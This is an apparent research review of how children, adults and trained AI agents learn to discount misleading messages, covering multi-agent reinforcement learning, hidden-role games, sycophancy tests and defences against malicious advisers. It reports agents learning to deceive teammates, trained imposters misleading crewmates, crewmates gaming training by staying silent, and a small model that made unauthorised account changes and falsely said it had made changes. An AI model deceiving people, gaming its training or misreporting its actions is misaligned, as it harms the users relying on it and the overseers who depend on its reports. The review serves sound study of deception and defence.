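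Poor self-control doesn't seem to explain why three-year-olds follow misleading advice. They readily reject a confident claim that contradicts what they can see, and five studies by Gail Heyman and colleagues found no robust link between self-control and vigilance. Three-year-olds also seem to understand that a statement can be false. When Mascaro told them directly that an informant's statement was "not true", they rejected it and worked out where the hidden object was. Many later misremembered the informant as having pointed to the right place.

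Three-year-olds can therefore infer the opposite of a false report if somebody tells them it is false. They seem not to expect that a speaker might mislead them. In *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars*, Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017) attribute this to a trusting stance that supports verbal communication. Mascaro and Morin suggest that such trust suits a child whose caregivers are mostly kind, and that children revise it when they start spending more time with their peers.

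Whether children discount a report also depends on its form. Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old* describes experiments by the psychologist Vikram Jaswal in which three-year-olds were more likely to keep believing an adult's spoken lies than a false visual cue. In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) found that three- and four-year-olds learned to avoid a box that a malevolent informant indicated with an unfamiliar marker or arrow. The children may have been reversing a liar's report, or they may have learned that the signal meant "empty", a possibility Mascaro and Morin raise about similar experiments.

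Adults sometimes use the double bluff from the Pinsk joke, telling the truth because they expect the listener to disbelieve it. This misleads a listener who reverses every report. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of 34 adults who sent messages about which of two options would pay the listener more. The senders sometimes used this double bluff.

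### Which experiences teach scepticism

Adults do learn from deception, but mostly when it happens to them. Each of Ettinger and Jehiel's listeners played five games, with senders assigned at random. In the standard version, the share of trusting listeners was 56% in the last game, the same as in the first two, but listeners who had already met a sender that told the truth four times and then lied behaved differently from those who had not. In another version, the researchers told listeners what human senders earned. The table shows how listeners behaved in the last two games after hearing four true reports.

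| Listener's experience | Still trusting in period 5 | Became cautious in period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive not stated, never deceived this way | 74% | 3% |
| Motive not stated, deceived at least once | 48% | 30% |
| Motive stated, never deceived this way | 42% | 17% |
| Motive stated, deceived at least once | 13% | 60% |

The groups are small, but the differences are large, and because pairing was random, the experience itself probably caused much of the change. Knowing the sender's motive seems to help a listener understand a betrayal. A lie in period 5 might otherwise look like bad luck, but a listener who knows the motive can see why the sender waited.

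A stated motive was not enough to protect listeners at first. In the first two games of that version, senders who used the tactic still earned much more than the others (375 points against 298, then 386 against 257), but the advantage disappeared from the third game on. Adults in Oktar and colleagues' experiments responded to a motive immediately, but they only had to judge one piece of advice at a time, while Ettinger and Jehiel's listeners had to foresee that someone with a motive to lie might first tell the truth.

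Raising the stakes in period 5 from five to ten times those of the other periods increased the share of listeners who became cautious only from 24% to 30%. A general warning about how often people lie did not protect listeners either, because it gave no information about when they would lie.

Prompt feedback helps if it reveals the kind of deception the listener needs to learn about. Jin and colleagues' listeners needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough of silence, which is easy to misjudge when nobody reveals what the sender withheld. But when a deceiver tells the truth at first to build trust, feedback shows only that the early reports were true, which makes the listener more trusting just before the lie. Three-year-olds in the sticker game still followed the adult's pointing, even though they were told the adult's motive and got feedback after every trial.

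A trick can keep working even if everyone who falls for it learns from it. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones.

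## Do trained artificial agents learn to discount misleading messages?

If one artificial agent learned to recognize a trick, engineers could copy it, and every copy could recognize the trick too. Experienced people can't pass on their caution to their replacements as easily. But copying also helps deceivers, because a deceiver can practise on one copy until it finds a trick that works on all of them.

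An agent can learn to discount misleading messages in three senses. It may work out during a single game or conversation that a particular sender is lying, as the careful listener did when it opened box A and found it empty. Training on many games may teach it a policy that it applies in every new game, such as doubting players who accuse others without evidence. Or it may keep discounting misleading messages from a sender that changes its methods in response. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that uses a simple trust score can detect a liar during a game without any training, and a listener trained against many liars may still believe one that lies in a new way.

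Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy.

### A team that retrains against a liar

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team of agents and then replaced one member with a new agent whose training rewarded only its own success. In their main task, six agents explore a grid with obstacles, and an agent earns a reward whenever it enters a square that no agent has visited. Each agent sees only its surroundings, so it exchanges messages with others within range. The messages are lists of numbers, and the agents develop their meaning during training.

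In a variant of this task, only squares in the right half of the grid earn a reward. In another, 16 agents try to reach and stay at assigned places, but no two can occupy the same square. The newcomer trained while the team's policy stayed fixed, and then the team resumed training. The table shows the average return per agent.

| Task | Agents | Before the newcomer | Newcomer can't send messages | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
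|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | newcomer | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Half the grid | team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | newcomer | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Assigned places | team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | newcomer | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages more than doubled the newcomer's return in every task and hurt the team's performance. To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct, from each message, what its sender had seen. The team's messages were truthful, but the newcomer's misled the others about which squares were already covered, although nobody had programmed it to lie. When the researchers separated the agents' areas so that they had nothing to compete for, the newcomer's messages no longer affected performance. This agrees with Alon and colleagues' view that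 deception depends on conflicting interests.

The team recovered most of its losses by retraining, and the newcomer ended up earning less than it had when it couldn't send messages. The retrained team was probably still making good use of honest messages rather than just ignoring everyone, because it scored 50.8 in the half-grid task, while a team that never communicated averaged only 38.9, even without a newcomer.

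Training had therefore taught the team to discount messages, but only from a single sender that had stopped learning. The newcomer also encoded its messages differently from the team, so the team may have learned to ignore messages encoded that way without learning anything about lies in general. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at the same time to future work.

### Checking messages against actions

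Retraining is slow, and a lying agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) used the same grid task to test a defence that works within a single episode and needs no further training.

In their design, agents share what they observe. The listener takes a sender's message at face value, works out what it would do itself if it had seen those things, and compares this with what the sender actually does. Honest teammates all have the same policy, so their actions should match the listener's expectation. To allow for small differences, the listener calculates:

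gap = value of the action the listener would choose − value of the action the sender took

It calculates both values assuming the sender's message is true. If the gap between them is below a set threshold, the sender's action counts as consistent with its message.

The listener's trust in each sender starts at 1. It rises after a consistent action and falls after an inconsistent one, by an amount that depends on how common such actions have been:

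change in trust = s × (actions of that kind so far ÷ steps so far)

For example, if s is 0.5 and a sender's action on the tenth step is its fourth inconsistent one, the listener's trust in it falls by 0.2. This gives the listener a record of the sender's reliability, much like the ones online marketplaces keep, but the listener judges messages using its model of an honest teammate, so it doesn't need anyone to reveal which ones were true.

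Piazza and Behzadan compared this defence with a message filter that does not model the sender. The filter uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise its training data in a few numbers. The filter learns what the team's messages normally look like and rejects any whose summary is too far from the usual range. Under ideal conditions, the two defences protected the team about equally well.

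The team then retrained in the presence of the self-interested agent, and the team's honest messages changed. The filter had learned what the old messages looked like, so it rejected many of the new ones and no longer helped. The theory-of-mind defence worked as well as before because it checks whether a sender's actions fit its messages, which remains useful when the messages change.

However, the theory-of-mind defence was too suspicious. It distrusted honest teammates more often than it trusted the self-interested agent, although its judgements improved during an episode. An honest agent might act unexpectedly because it has misread its situation. *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Piazza, 2026) lists both incomplete awareness of a situation and misaligned objectives as possible causes of deceptive behaviour.

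With this defence, an agent clearly infers within an episode that a sender is unreliable, but using a rule that the researchers designed rather than one it learned. The listener also needs to see what the sender does and to know an honest sender's policy, which is easy in a team of identical agents and much harder among strangers. A liar could pass the test by behaving as though its false messages were true. It would give up some squares by doing so, just as Alon and colleagues' buyer had to walk to the wrong fruit to bluff, so the defence might still make lying less rewarding. Piazza and Behzadan kept the self-interested agent's policy fixed, so their experiments do not show how well the defence would work against a liar trained to beat it.

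### Hidden-role games

Games such as Werewolf are a harder test, because a listener doesn't know which players are on its side. In Avalon, a similar game, the evil players know their partners, while most good players know only their own role. Players propose teams for a series of missions and vote on the proposals, and an evil player who gets onto a team can make its mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide that knowledge. After the good side succeeds in its missions, the evil side can still win if one of its members, the Assassin, correctly identifies Merlin.

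*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) introduced DeepRole, a program that outperformed both human players and earlier programs at Avalon. It uses counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards choices that would have served it better. DeepRole combines this with deductive reasoning. For example, if a mission with two members fails, at least one of them must be evil, so it can rule out every possibility in which both are good, whatever the players say.

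DeepRole combines a policy learned in training with inference about the other players during a game. It trained through self-play, so the deceivers it faced improved along with it. But the reports it had to interpret were actions, such as votes and proposals, and its creators left language to future work.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to play a version of the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms on a grid. The crewmates try to complete tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice, and then they vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter.

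Training that rewarded crewmates only for completing tasks and winning made them better at the game but not at identifying the imposter. Even a model that could already identify the imposter soon lost the ability under this training and became equally likely to vote for any player. Winning or losing gives little information about whether a crewmate listened well, because a crewmate can lose after voting correctly or win after voting wrongly.

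Sarkar and colleagues therefore gave the crewmates more frequent feedback. Between messages, the game asks each crewmate whom it would vote for, and training reduces the following loss:

listening loss = −log P(true imposter)

P is the probability that the crewmate assigns to voting for the real imposter. If P is 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if P is 0.90, the loss is 0.11. Training therefore penalises a crewmate immediately for believing a false accusation, even if its side goes on to win. Speakers also earn a reward equal to the total change in the crewmates' probabilities for the real imposter. A message that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 for each of three crewmates earns 0.6.

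The full method doubled the win rate compared with training on wins and tasks alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss, and the reward for speaking added relatively little.

The researchers then trained imposters to mislead these crewmates, rewarding them for messages that made the crewmates less sure of the truth. Over several rounds, each side trained against earlier versions of the other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, and training new imposters against them did not reduce it by much. This is good evidence that a trained listener can withstand deceivers that adapt to it. However, crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so the win rate is an imperfect measure of listening.

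The crewmates did not detect every lie. Some imposters copied the crewmates' way of speaking and accused someone else. Crewmates that had not witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims, so they sometimes helped the imposter.

In one set of training runs, crewmates won almost every game without learning to judge messages. They stayed silent during discussions, so only the imposter spoke, and then voted out whoever had spoken. This strategy would have failed as soon as an imposter learned to keep quiet. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by leaving one crewmate out of the training, so that the others couldn't rely on everyone following the same private convention.

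### Rewarding the inference rather than the win

A larger study found the same weakness in training on wins. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small open language models on six hidden-role games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 but fell to 0.38 by the end of training. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to only 0.39.

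An agent that always played the Assassin was an exception, and improved steadily when rewarded only for winning. The Assassin can win just by working out which player is Merlin, so a win or loss gives it unusually clear feedback about how well it read the other players. The agent also learned to say very little until its final choice of who Merlin was.

Zhang and colleagues next rewarded models directly for identifying hidden roles from the record of a game. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from about 55% to 78% accuracy in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The researchers also measured how its beliefs changed during a game. For Avalon, the table gives its accuracy in telling good players from evil ones. For Werewolf, it gives an F1 score, which is high only if the model labels most of the wolves and few of the villagers as wolves.

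| Stage of the game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model did worse as a game went on, even though it had more evidence. After training, it did better in the later stages than in the first. Some of the difference between stages may be because only undecided games reach a third day, but this would not explain why the order reversed after training. Training seems to have taught the model how to learn about other players during a game, which connects the first two senses of learning to discount.

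The researchers then trained a single policy to control every good player at once. They rewarded it mainly for identifying roles and for influencing votes in useful ways, and used the win rate only to check its progress. In nine-player Werewolf, its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. They also tested the policy against wolves controlled by nine language models, playing 100 games against each model. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

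These results show that the policy can work against new models, but those models may not deceive in new ways. *Playing Along* (2026) trained an agent to plant false beliefs in an attacker and found that the attacker's strategy affected the difficulty of the task more than the attacker's underlying model did. If the nine models all lied in similar ways, winning against them would not show that the policy could handle an unfamiliar kind of deception.

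The high win rates might also be explained by the good players recognising one another's style of speech, since the same policy controlled all of them and a different model controlled the wolves. Sarkar and colleagues' silent crewmates relied on a cruder version of the same idea. But Zhang and colleagues' policy identified wolves with F1 scores of only 0.52 to 0.64 in these games, so if it used such a cue, the cue was not very reliable.

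The wolves in these tests also did not learn from their defeats. Zhang and colleagues warn that if both sides learned at once, their strategies might escalate or cycle. The same kind of training can improve deceivers. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an ally of the werewolf for drawing votes towards an innocent player, and the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48% for the model that improved most, DeepSeek-7B. *AVCORP* (2026), which concerns agents that users or other agents try to deceive, describes a similar escalation, which arises because an investigator has to model how the deceiver is modelling the investigator.

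### Learning when to accept a correction

Players in Werewolf know that somebody is lying to them. In most conversations, someone who disagrees may well be right, so a listener that learns only to resist persuasion will also reject useful corrections. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained language models to resist misleading persuasion and accept useful corrections.

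They had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers generated several possible replies, for example from a model told to argue logically or appeal to emotion, or from one told to be receptive or resistant. Each reply led to further replies, so the conversations formed a tree. A reply's score was the number of correct answers in it and in everything that followed from it:

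score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the scores of the replies to it

In persuasion-balanced training, researchers compared alternative replies at the same point in a conversation and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. A reply such as "I disagree" can earn a high score if it stops the discussion from settling on a wrong answer. Examples in which a model should resist persuasion were more common than those in which it should give way, so the researchers removed some of the resistance examples to make the numbers equal.

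For comparison, the researchers trained other models only on examples of resisting or only on examples of accepting. They then tested models by challenging correct answers and correcting wrong ones, in equal numbers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model.

| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a right correction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
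| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model that gave way equally often to correct and incorrect challenges would have an overall accuracy of at most 50%, so the untrained model was only slightly better than one that couldn't tell them apart. Balanced training improved the model's responses to both kinds of challenge, which means it made the model better at distinguishing them and didn't only change how readily it gave way. It also raised the overall accuracy of the two smaller models, from 45.4% to 56.1% and from 43.2% to 61.0%.

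Training on resistance alone fails because every example rewards the model for disagreeing. The simplest policy that fits such examples is to reject everything, whether or not the other speaker is right. In some runs, the large model refused to answer questions, which helps explain why it kept fewer right answers than before training.

A test that included only misleading messages would have hidden this failure. When an adversary argued for false answers, the untrained large model adopted the falsehood 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after training on resistance alone, so the resistance-only model appeared to be the best. When the researchers just asked models whether they were sure of their answers, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. The resistance-only model's accuracy barely changed,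 but it started at only about 44%.

Balanced training also helped the large model work with a weaker one. When a 70-billion-parameter model without this training discussed trivia questions with a weaker model, the weaker model often lowered its accuracy if the stronger model answered first. Balanced training mostly removed this effect, and the benefit carried over to common-sense reasoning questions. On those questions, the order of speaking changed the pair's final accuracy by 5.3 percentage points without balanced training, but by only 0.8 points when the stronger model had received it.

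Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with about 96% accuracy whether a trained model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its original answer and to the proposed one. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model was comparing how plausible the two answers were, and this worked because it often rated the right answer as plausible even when it had failed to generate that answer.

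Balanced training therefore gives a model a policy for judging claims that carries over to new questions. The training does not teach the model to work out during a conversation that a speaker is dishonest, and the study did not test the policy against persuaders that adapt. The policy should work best where the model already has some relevant knowledge. If a deceiver chose a subject the model knew little about and told a lie that sounded more plausible than the truth, the policy would lead the model to accept the lie.

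### Testing a defence on new deceivers

To show that a learned defence transfers, researchers would need to test a listener on kinds of deception missing from its training. For example, they could train it in the box game against senders that always say "A" or always invert the truth, then test it against a patient deceiver, or one that misleads by choosing which true statements to make. The listener's policy should stay fixed during the test, so that any increase in caution over a game would come from inference about the sender rather than further training.

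The next step would be to train new deceivers against the fixed listener, as Sarkar and colleagues did with their imposters. This should involve several different models and many attempts, because one weak deceiver's failure is little evidence that the defence works. *Playing Along* likewise left training against adaptive attackers to future work, and its finding about strategies suggests rewarding the deceivers for finding different tricks.

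Tests should also include honest senders, some of whom make mistakes, so that the listener can't succeed by rejecting every message. The same models should play both honest and deceptive senders, which would keep the listener from relying on differences in style. Researchers should report how often the listener accepts true messages and how often it rejects false ones, and compare its earnings with those of a listener that ignores all messages.

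If a defence transfers, the listener should earn more than that baseline when some senders are honest, and no less than it when all the senders are new deceivers. A listener that met this standard but fell below the baseline once the deceivers began training against it would have learned a policy that works against unfamiliar deceivers but not against those that adapt.

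## Can language models tell misleading advice from good advice?

A language model that becomes harder to mislead may also become harder to correct. This happened to the models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained only to resist persuasion. Many tests would miss this problem because they measure only how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. To test whether a model can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to offer it both and compare how often it accepts each.

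### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, uses two numbers to describe how a listener responds to right and wrong challenges. Sensitivity measures how well the listener tells them apart, and bias measures how readily it accepts challenges of either kind.

sensitivity = z(share of right challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(share of right challenges accepted) + z(share of wrong challenges accepted)]

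The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 30% becomes −0.52. A listener that accepts right and wrong challenges equally often has a sensitivity of zero. A listener's bias is negative if it accepts challenges readily and positive if it is reluctant to accept them.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of right challenges and 60% of wrong ones. Its sensitivity is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59, and its bias is −0.55. After its developers add a warning about manipulative users, it accepts 50% of right challenges and 30% of wrong ones. Its bias rises to 0.26 and its sensitivity is 0.52, so it accepts fewer challenges but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If half of all challenges are right, it responds correctly to 60% of challenges before and after the warning.

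Some of a model's sensitivity to the quality of advice may come from doubts about its own answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models switch more often when their first answer was wrong, perhaps because they were less confident in it. Such a model would accept more right challenges than wrong ones without judging the challenges themselves. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that give up a correct answer under pressure from models that never knew it, since most benchmarks count both as sycophancy.

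### Right and wrong challenges

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured sensitivity and bias in seven models. They asked each model questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept only the questions it answered the same way four times. A simulated user then challenged up to 150 of the model's right answers by pushing a wrong one, and up to 150 of its wrong answers by pushing the right one.

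The user never gave an argument. Some messages only disagreed, some claimed expertise and some repeated the same demand. Others named a textbook without reporting its contents, and the model couldn't look it up. The table compares the textbook citations with plain disagreement, which sometimes came with a statement of who the user was.

| Model | Disagreement: accepts wrong / right | Sensitivity | Citation: accepts wrong / right | Sensitivity |
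|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | 96% / 98% | – |

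Llama accepted almost every challenge, so its sensitivity can't be estimated reliably. When given a neutral request to double-check, it changed only 4% of its right answers, so it wasn't just answering at random. The two GPT-6 models were best at telling right challenges from wrong ones, but when the user simply disagreed, they rejected more than half of the right challenges.

Citing textbooks made five of the seven models more likely to give in to a user's challenge, and it made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. That decline is striking because the citations should have made the task easier. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so recognising the real ones would have been enough to identify the correct challenges. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the GPT-6 models rechecked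 the answer or recognised the book.

Stronger wording mattered much less than the kind of claim. Only Ministral 14B gave in more often as the wording grew stronger, while the GPT-6 models gave in less often. Models that gave in usually did so at the first challenge. Pressure may work differently in other settings. In tests of models that process audio, *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found that stronger feedback from users could increase both harmful and useful revisions, as would happen if the models became more likely to revise whether or not the feedback was right.

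### Telling a model to demand evidence

Basta and colleagues tried an obvious remedy with three of the models. They told them to recheck an answer when someone insisted or claimed expertise, but to change it only if an argument or fact held up.

When the user claimed expertise, the instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but also cut its acceptance of right ones from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna's acceptance rate fell from 7% to 1% for wrong challenges and from 61% to 32% for right ones. Ministral 3B accepted slightly more wrong challenges. The instruction mostly shifted the models' bias, as the warning did in the worked example.

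The clearest gain in sensitivity came when the user cited a textbook to Llama. Llama then accepted 70% of wrong challenges instead of 96%, and still accepted 97% of right ones. But it had started out accepting nearly every challenge, so part of the measured gain may reflect its move away from that extreme.

The test also put the instruction at a disadvantage. The instruction told models to ask for a reason when the user gave none, but the simulated user never answered, so models could not learn anything by asking. A model that demands evidence and gets none keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones, as happened under Alqithami's contracts. A fairer test would include users who can give evidence for a correct challenge.

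Training may do more than an instruction. If every failure to keep a right answer counts as giving in, the figures from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues imply that balanced training raised their largest model's sensitivity from about 0.41 to 1.34.

Models do much better when they have a clear rule and a reliable check. In a second study by Basta and colleagues, the seven models worked as customer-support agents. They were allowed to change the email address on an account only if the system reported that the user had entered a valid code. In 960 conversations each, five of the models never made the change, or claimed to, without a valid code, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had earlier abandoned nearly every answer under pressure.

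The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B refused about half of the verified requests, and sometimes told users it had made a change when it hadn't. The stronger models didn't have to do the difficult part, because the system had already determined whether the user was telling the truth.

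### Bad advice during a task

An agent carrying out a task seldom gets such a clear signal. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three kinds of task. In web navigation, the agent had to follow links to find a safe download of a video game among sites that carried viruses. In online shopping, it had to choose the best of several listings, one of which was a scam. In coding, it had to choose which of four proposed changes would fix a security flaw.

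The adviser was a separate model, GPT-5, which had access to the correct choice and instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. A malicious adviser might recommend the scam, citing its very low price, or raise far-fetched objections to the working code.

Without advice, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1%, and malicious advice lowered it to 30.6%. If half of all advisers were malicious, an agent that responded to advice this way would succeed about 61% of the time, so it would do better to ignore advice.

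There were only ten shopping tasks, ten coding tasks and four web tasks, so each web task was worth 25 points of a model's score. Under malicious advice, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in web navigation but lost only 10 points in coding. Differences like this are hard to interpret with so few tasks. The overall fall in scores is much better supported, because every model did worse under malicious advice in all three kinds of task.

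Skill at a task seemed to give models little protection against malicious advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between success without advice and success under malicious advice was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance. But with so few combinations, even a fairly strong link could go undetected, especially as the six models had similar average scores without advice, between 67% and 74%.

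Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible action). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54, and all six models rated the helpful advice higher. The models could therefore tell the two apart when asked, although malicious advice usually misled them when they had to act.

These averages don't show how often a model followed advice it had just rated as harmful. A model might have given low ratings mainly to the bad advice it would have rejected anyway. To find out, researchers would need to compare the rating with the action on each task.

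### A Bayesian add-on

Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", an add-on that makes the agent use its own ratings. For each decision it works as follows:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts only the action that it recommends.
2. A second query, which does not see the advice, gives the outcome of that action a rating, v, from −1 to 1.
3. A third query, which sees neither the advice nor the rating, chooses the action the agent would take on its own.
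4. The add-on uses the rating to update λ, its trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5.
5. If the adviser's action differs from the agent's own choice, the add-on follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of the agent's ability at the task.

For the update, the add-on treats (1 + v) ÷ 2 as the probability of seeing such a rating if the adviser is helpful, and (1 − v) ÷ 2 as the probability if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule combines these with the old λ to give a probability, p, that the adviser is helpful. The add-on then moves part of the way towards p:

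new λ = old λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − old λ)

If the agent rates the first recommendation at −0.5, p is 0.25 and λ falls to 0.44. If the rating is 0.5, p is 0.75 and λ rises to 0.56. An agent with a τ of 0.7 ignores the adviser in both cases. It would follow an adviser's first recommendation only if it rated that recommendation above 0.89.

Robinson and colleagues mainly set τ to each model's estimated success rate without advice. With the add-on, agents succeeded 66.9% of the time under malicious advice and 73.9% under helpful advice. Both figures are close to the 71.2% they achieved alone, so the add-on protected them largely by making them ignore the adviser. A reminder that the advice might be manipulative protected them less, with success rates of 48.7% under malicious advice and 75.5% under helpful advice.

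The results differ when τ is lower. The shopping and coding tasks each require only one decision, so when τ is 0.5, the add-on follows the adviser whenever the rating is above zero. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task (success without advice) | Advice | No add-on | τ = estimated ability | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (66.7%) | malicious | 40.8% | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| | helpful | 98.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
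| Shopping (67.8%) | malicious | 21.7% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| | helpful | 91.7% | 71.7% | 93.3% |
| Web navigation (79.2%) | malicious | 29.2% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| | helpful | 83.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In the coding and shopping tasks, the models' own ratings distinguished malicious advice from helpful advice. With τ at 0.5, agents resisted malicious advice better than they did without the add-on and lost none of the benefit of helpful advice. If half of the advisers were malicious, these agents would succeed about 77% of the time, compared with 67% if they ignored all advice.

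The same setting failed badly in web navigation, where the models rated even good links only 0.05 on average. The add-on depends on accurate ratings. In a test on ten puzzles from Sokoban, a box-pushing game, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple reminder gave more protection than the add-on.

In tasks with several steps, a patient deceiver could also exploit the add-on. Suppose the agent rates three of an adviser's recommendations at 0.9 each, which raises its trust from 0.50 to 0.90. If it rates the next recommendation at −0.5, trust falls only to 0.86, so an agent with a τ of 0.7 would follow advice it had correctly judged harmful. The add-on could avoid this by blocking any action with a clearly negative rating, however much the agent trusted the adviser.

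### Impossible statistics

A source can also mislead by making weak evidence look rigorous. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six models would check the figures in a workplace discussion. Four sources gave conflicting estimates, and the model had to give its own. In some trials, one source supported its estimate with statistics that could not be right.

In one case, an analyst claimed that a company kept 49% of its customers, while the other analysts put the figure at around 82%. The first analyst gave a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 48.97% to 49.03%. With a sample of 2,400 customers, the interval should have been about four percentage points wide.

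When the researchers showed models a claim of this kind by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They were less consistent at spotting an impossible correlation in a public health example, and they rarely noticed an impossible p-value in a marketing one. The models could find specific flaws, but they also criticised every valid claim they reviewed.

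To measure a source's influence, Pradhan and Goley calculated:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

In the example, a model that settled on 60% would give the analyst an influence of 0.67. The table shows the average influence of a source that disagreed with all the others, across the three subjects. The last two columns show the results when the researchers gave the model a checklist of the exact kinds of error to look for.

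| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

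Without the checklist, impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produced blanket scepticism, because the models that came to trust impossible figures much less also trusted valid figures less. Their results are somewhat more encouraging than that, since the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible figures in all six models. It therefore made the models better at telling the two apart, as well as more sceptical overall. But it is not a practical defence, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what is wrong.

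The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the problem but still endorsed the source. In the customer example, across the five models whose reasoning was visible, doubts about the interval appeared in 12% to 29% of trials. In 48% to 77% of those trials, the reasoning still endorsed the source. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described the interval as suspicious but still gave the analyst's figures significant weight, and the model estimated 52–55%.

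Pradhan and Goley also applied linear probes to Qwen and OLMo. These are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another. When a model was given a claim alone, the probes could separate valid from impossible statistics, with an average score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the four-source discussion, the score fell to 0.52 for Qwen and 0.56 for OLMo. Other probes could still detect whether the source's description of its methods suited the question.

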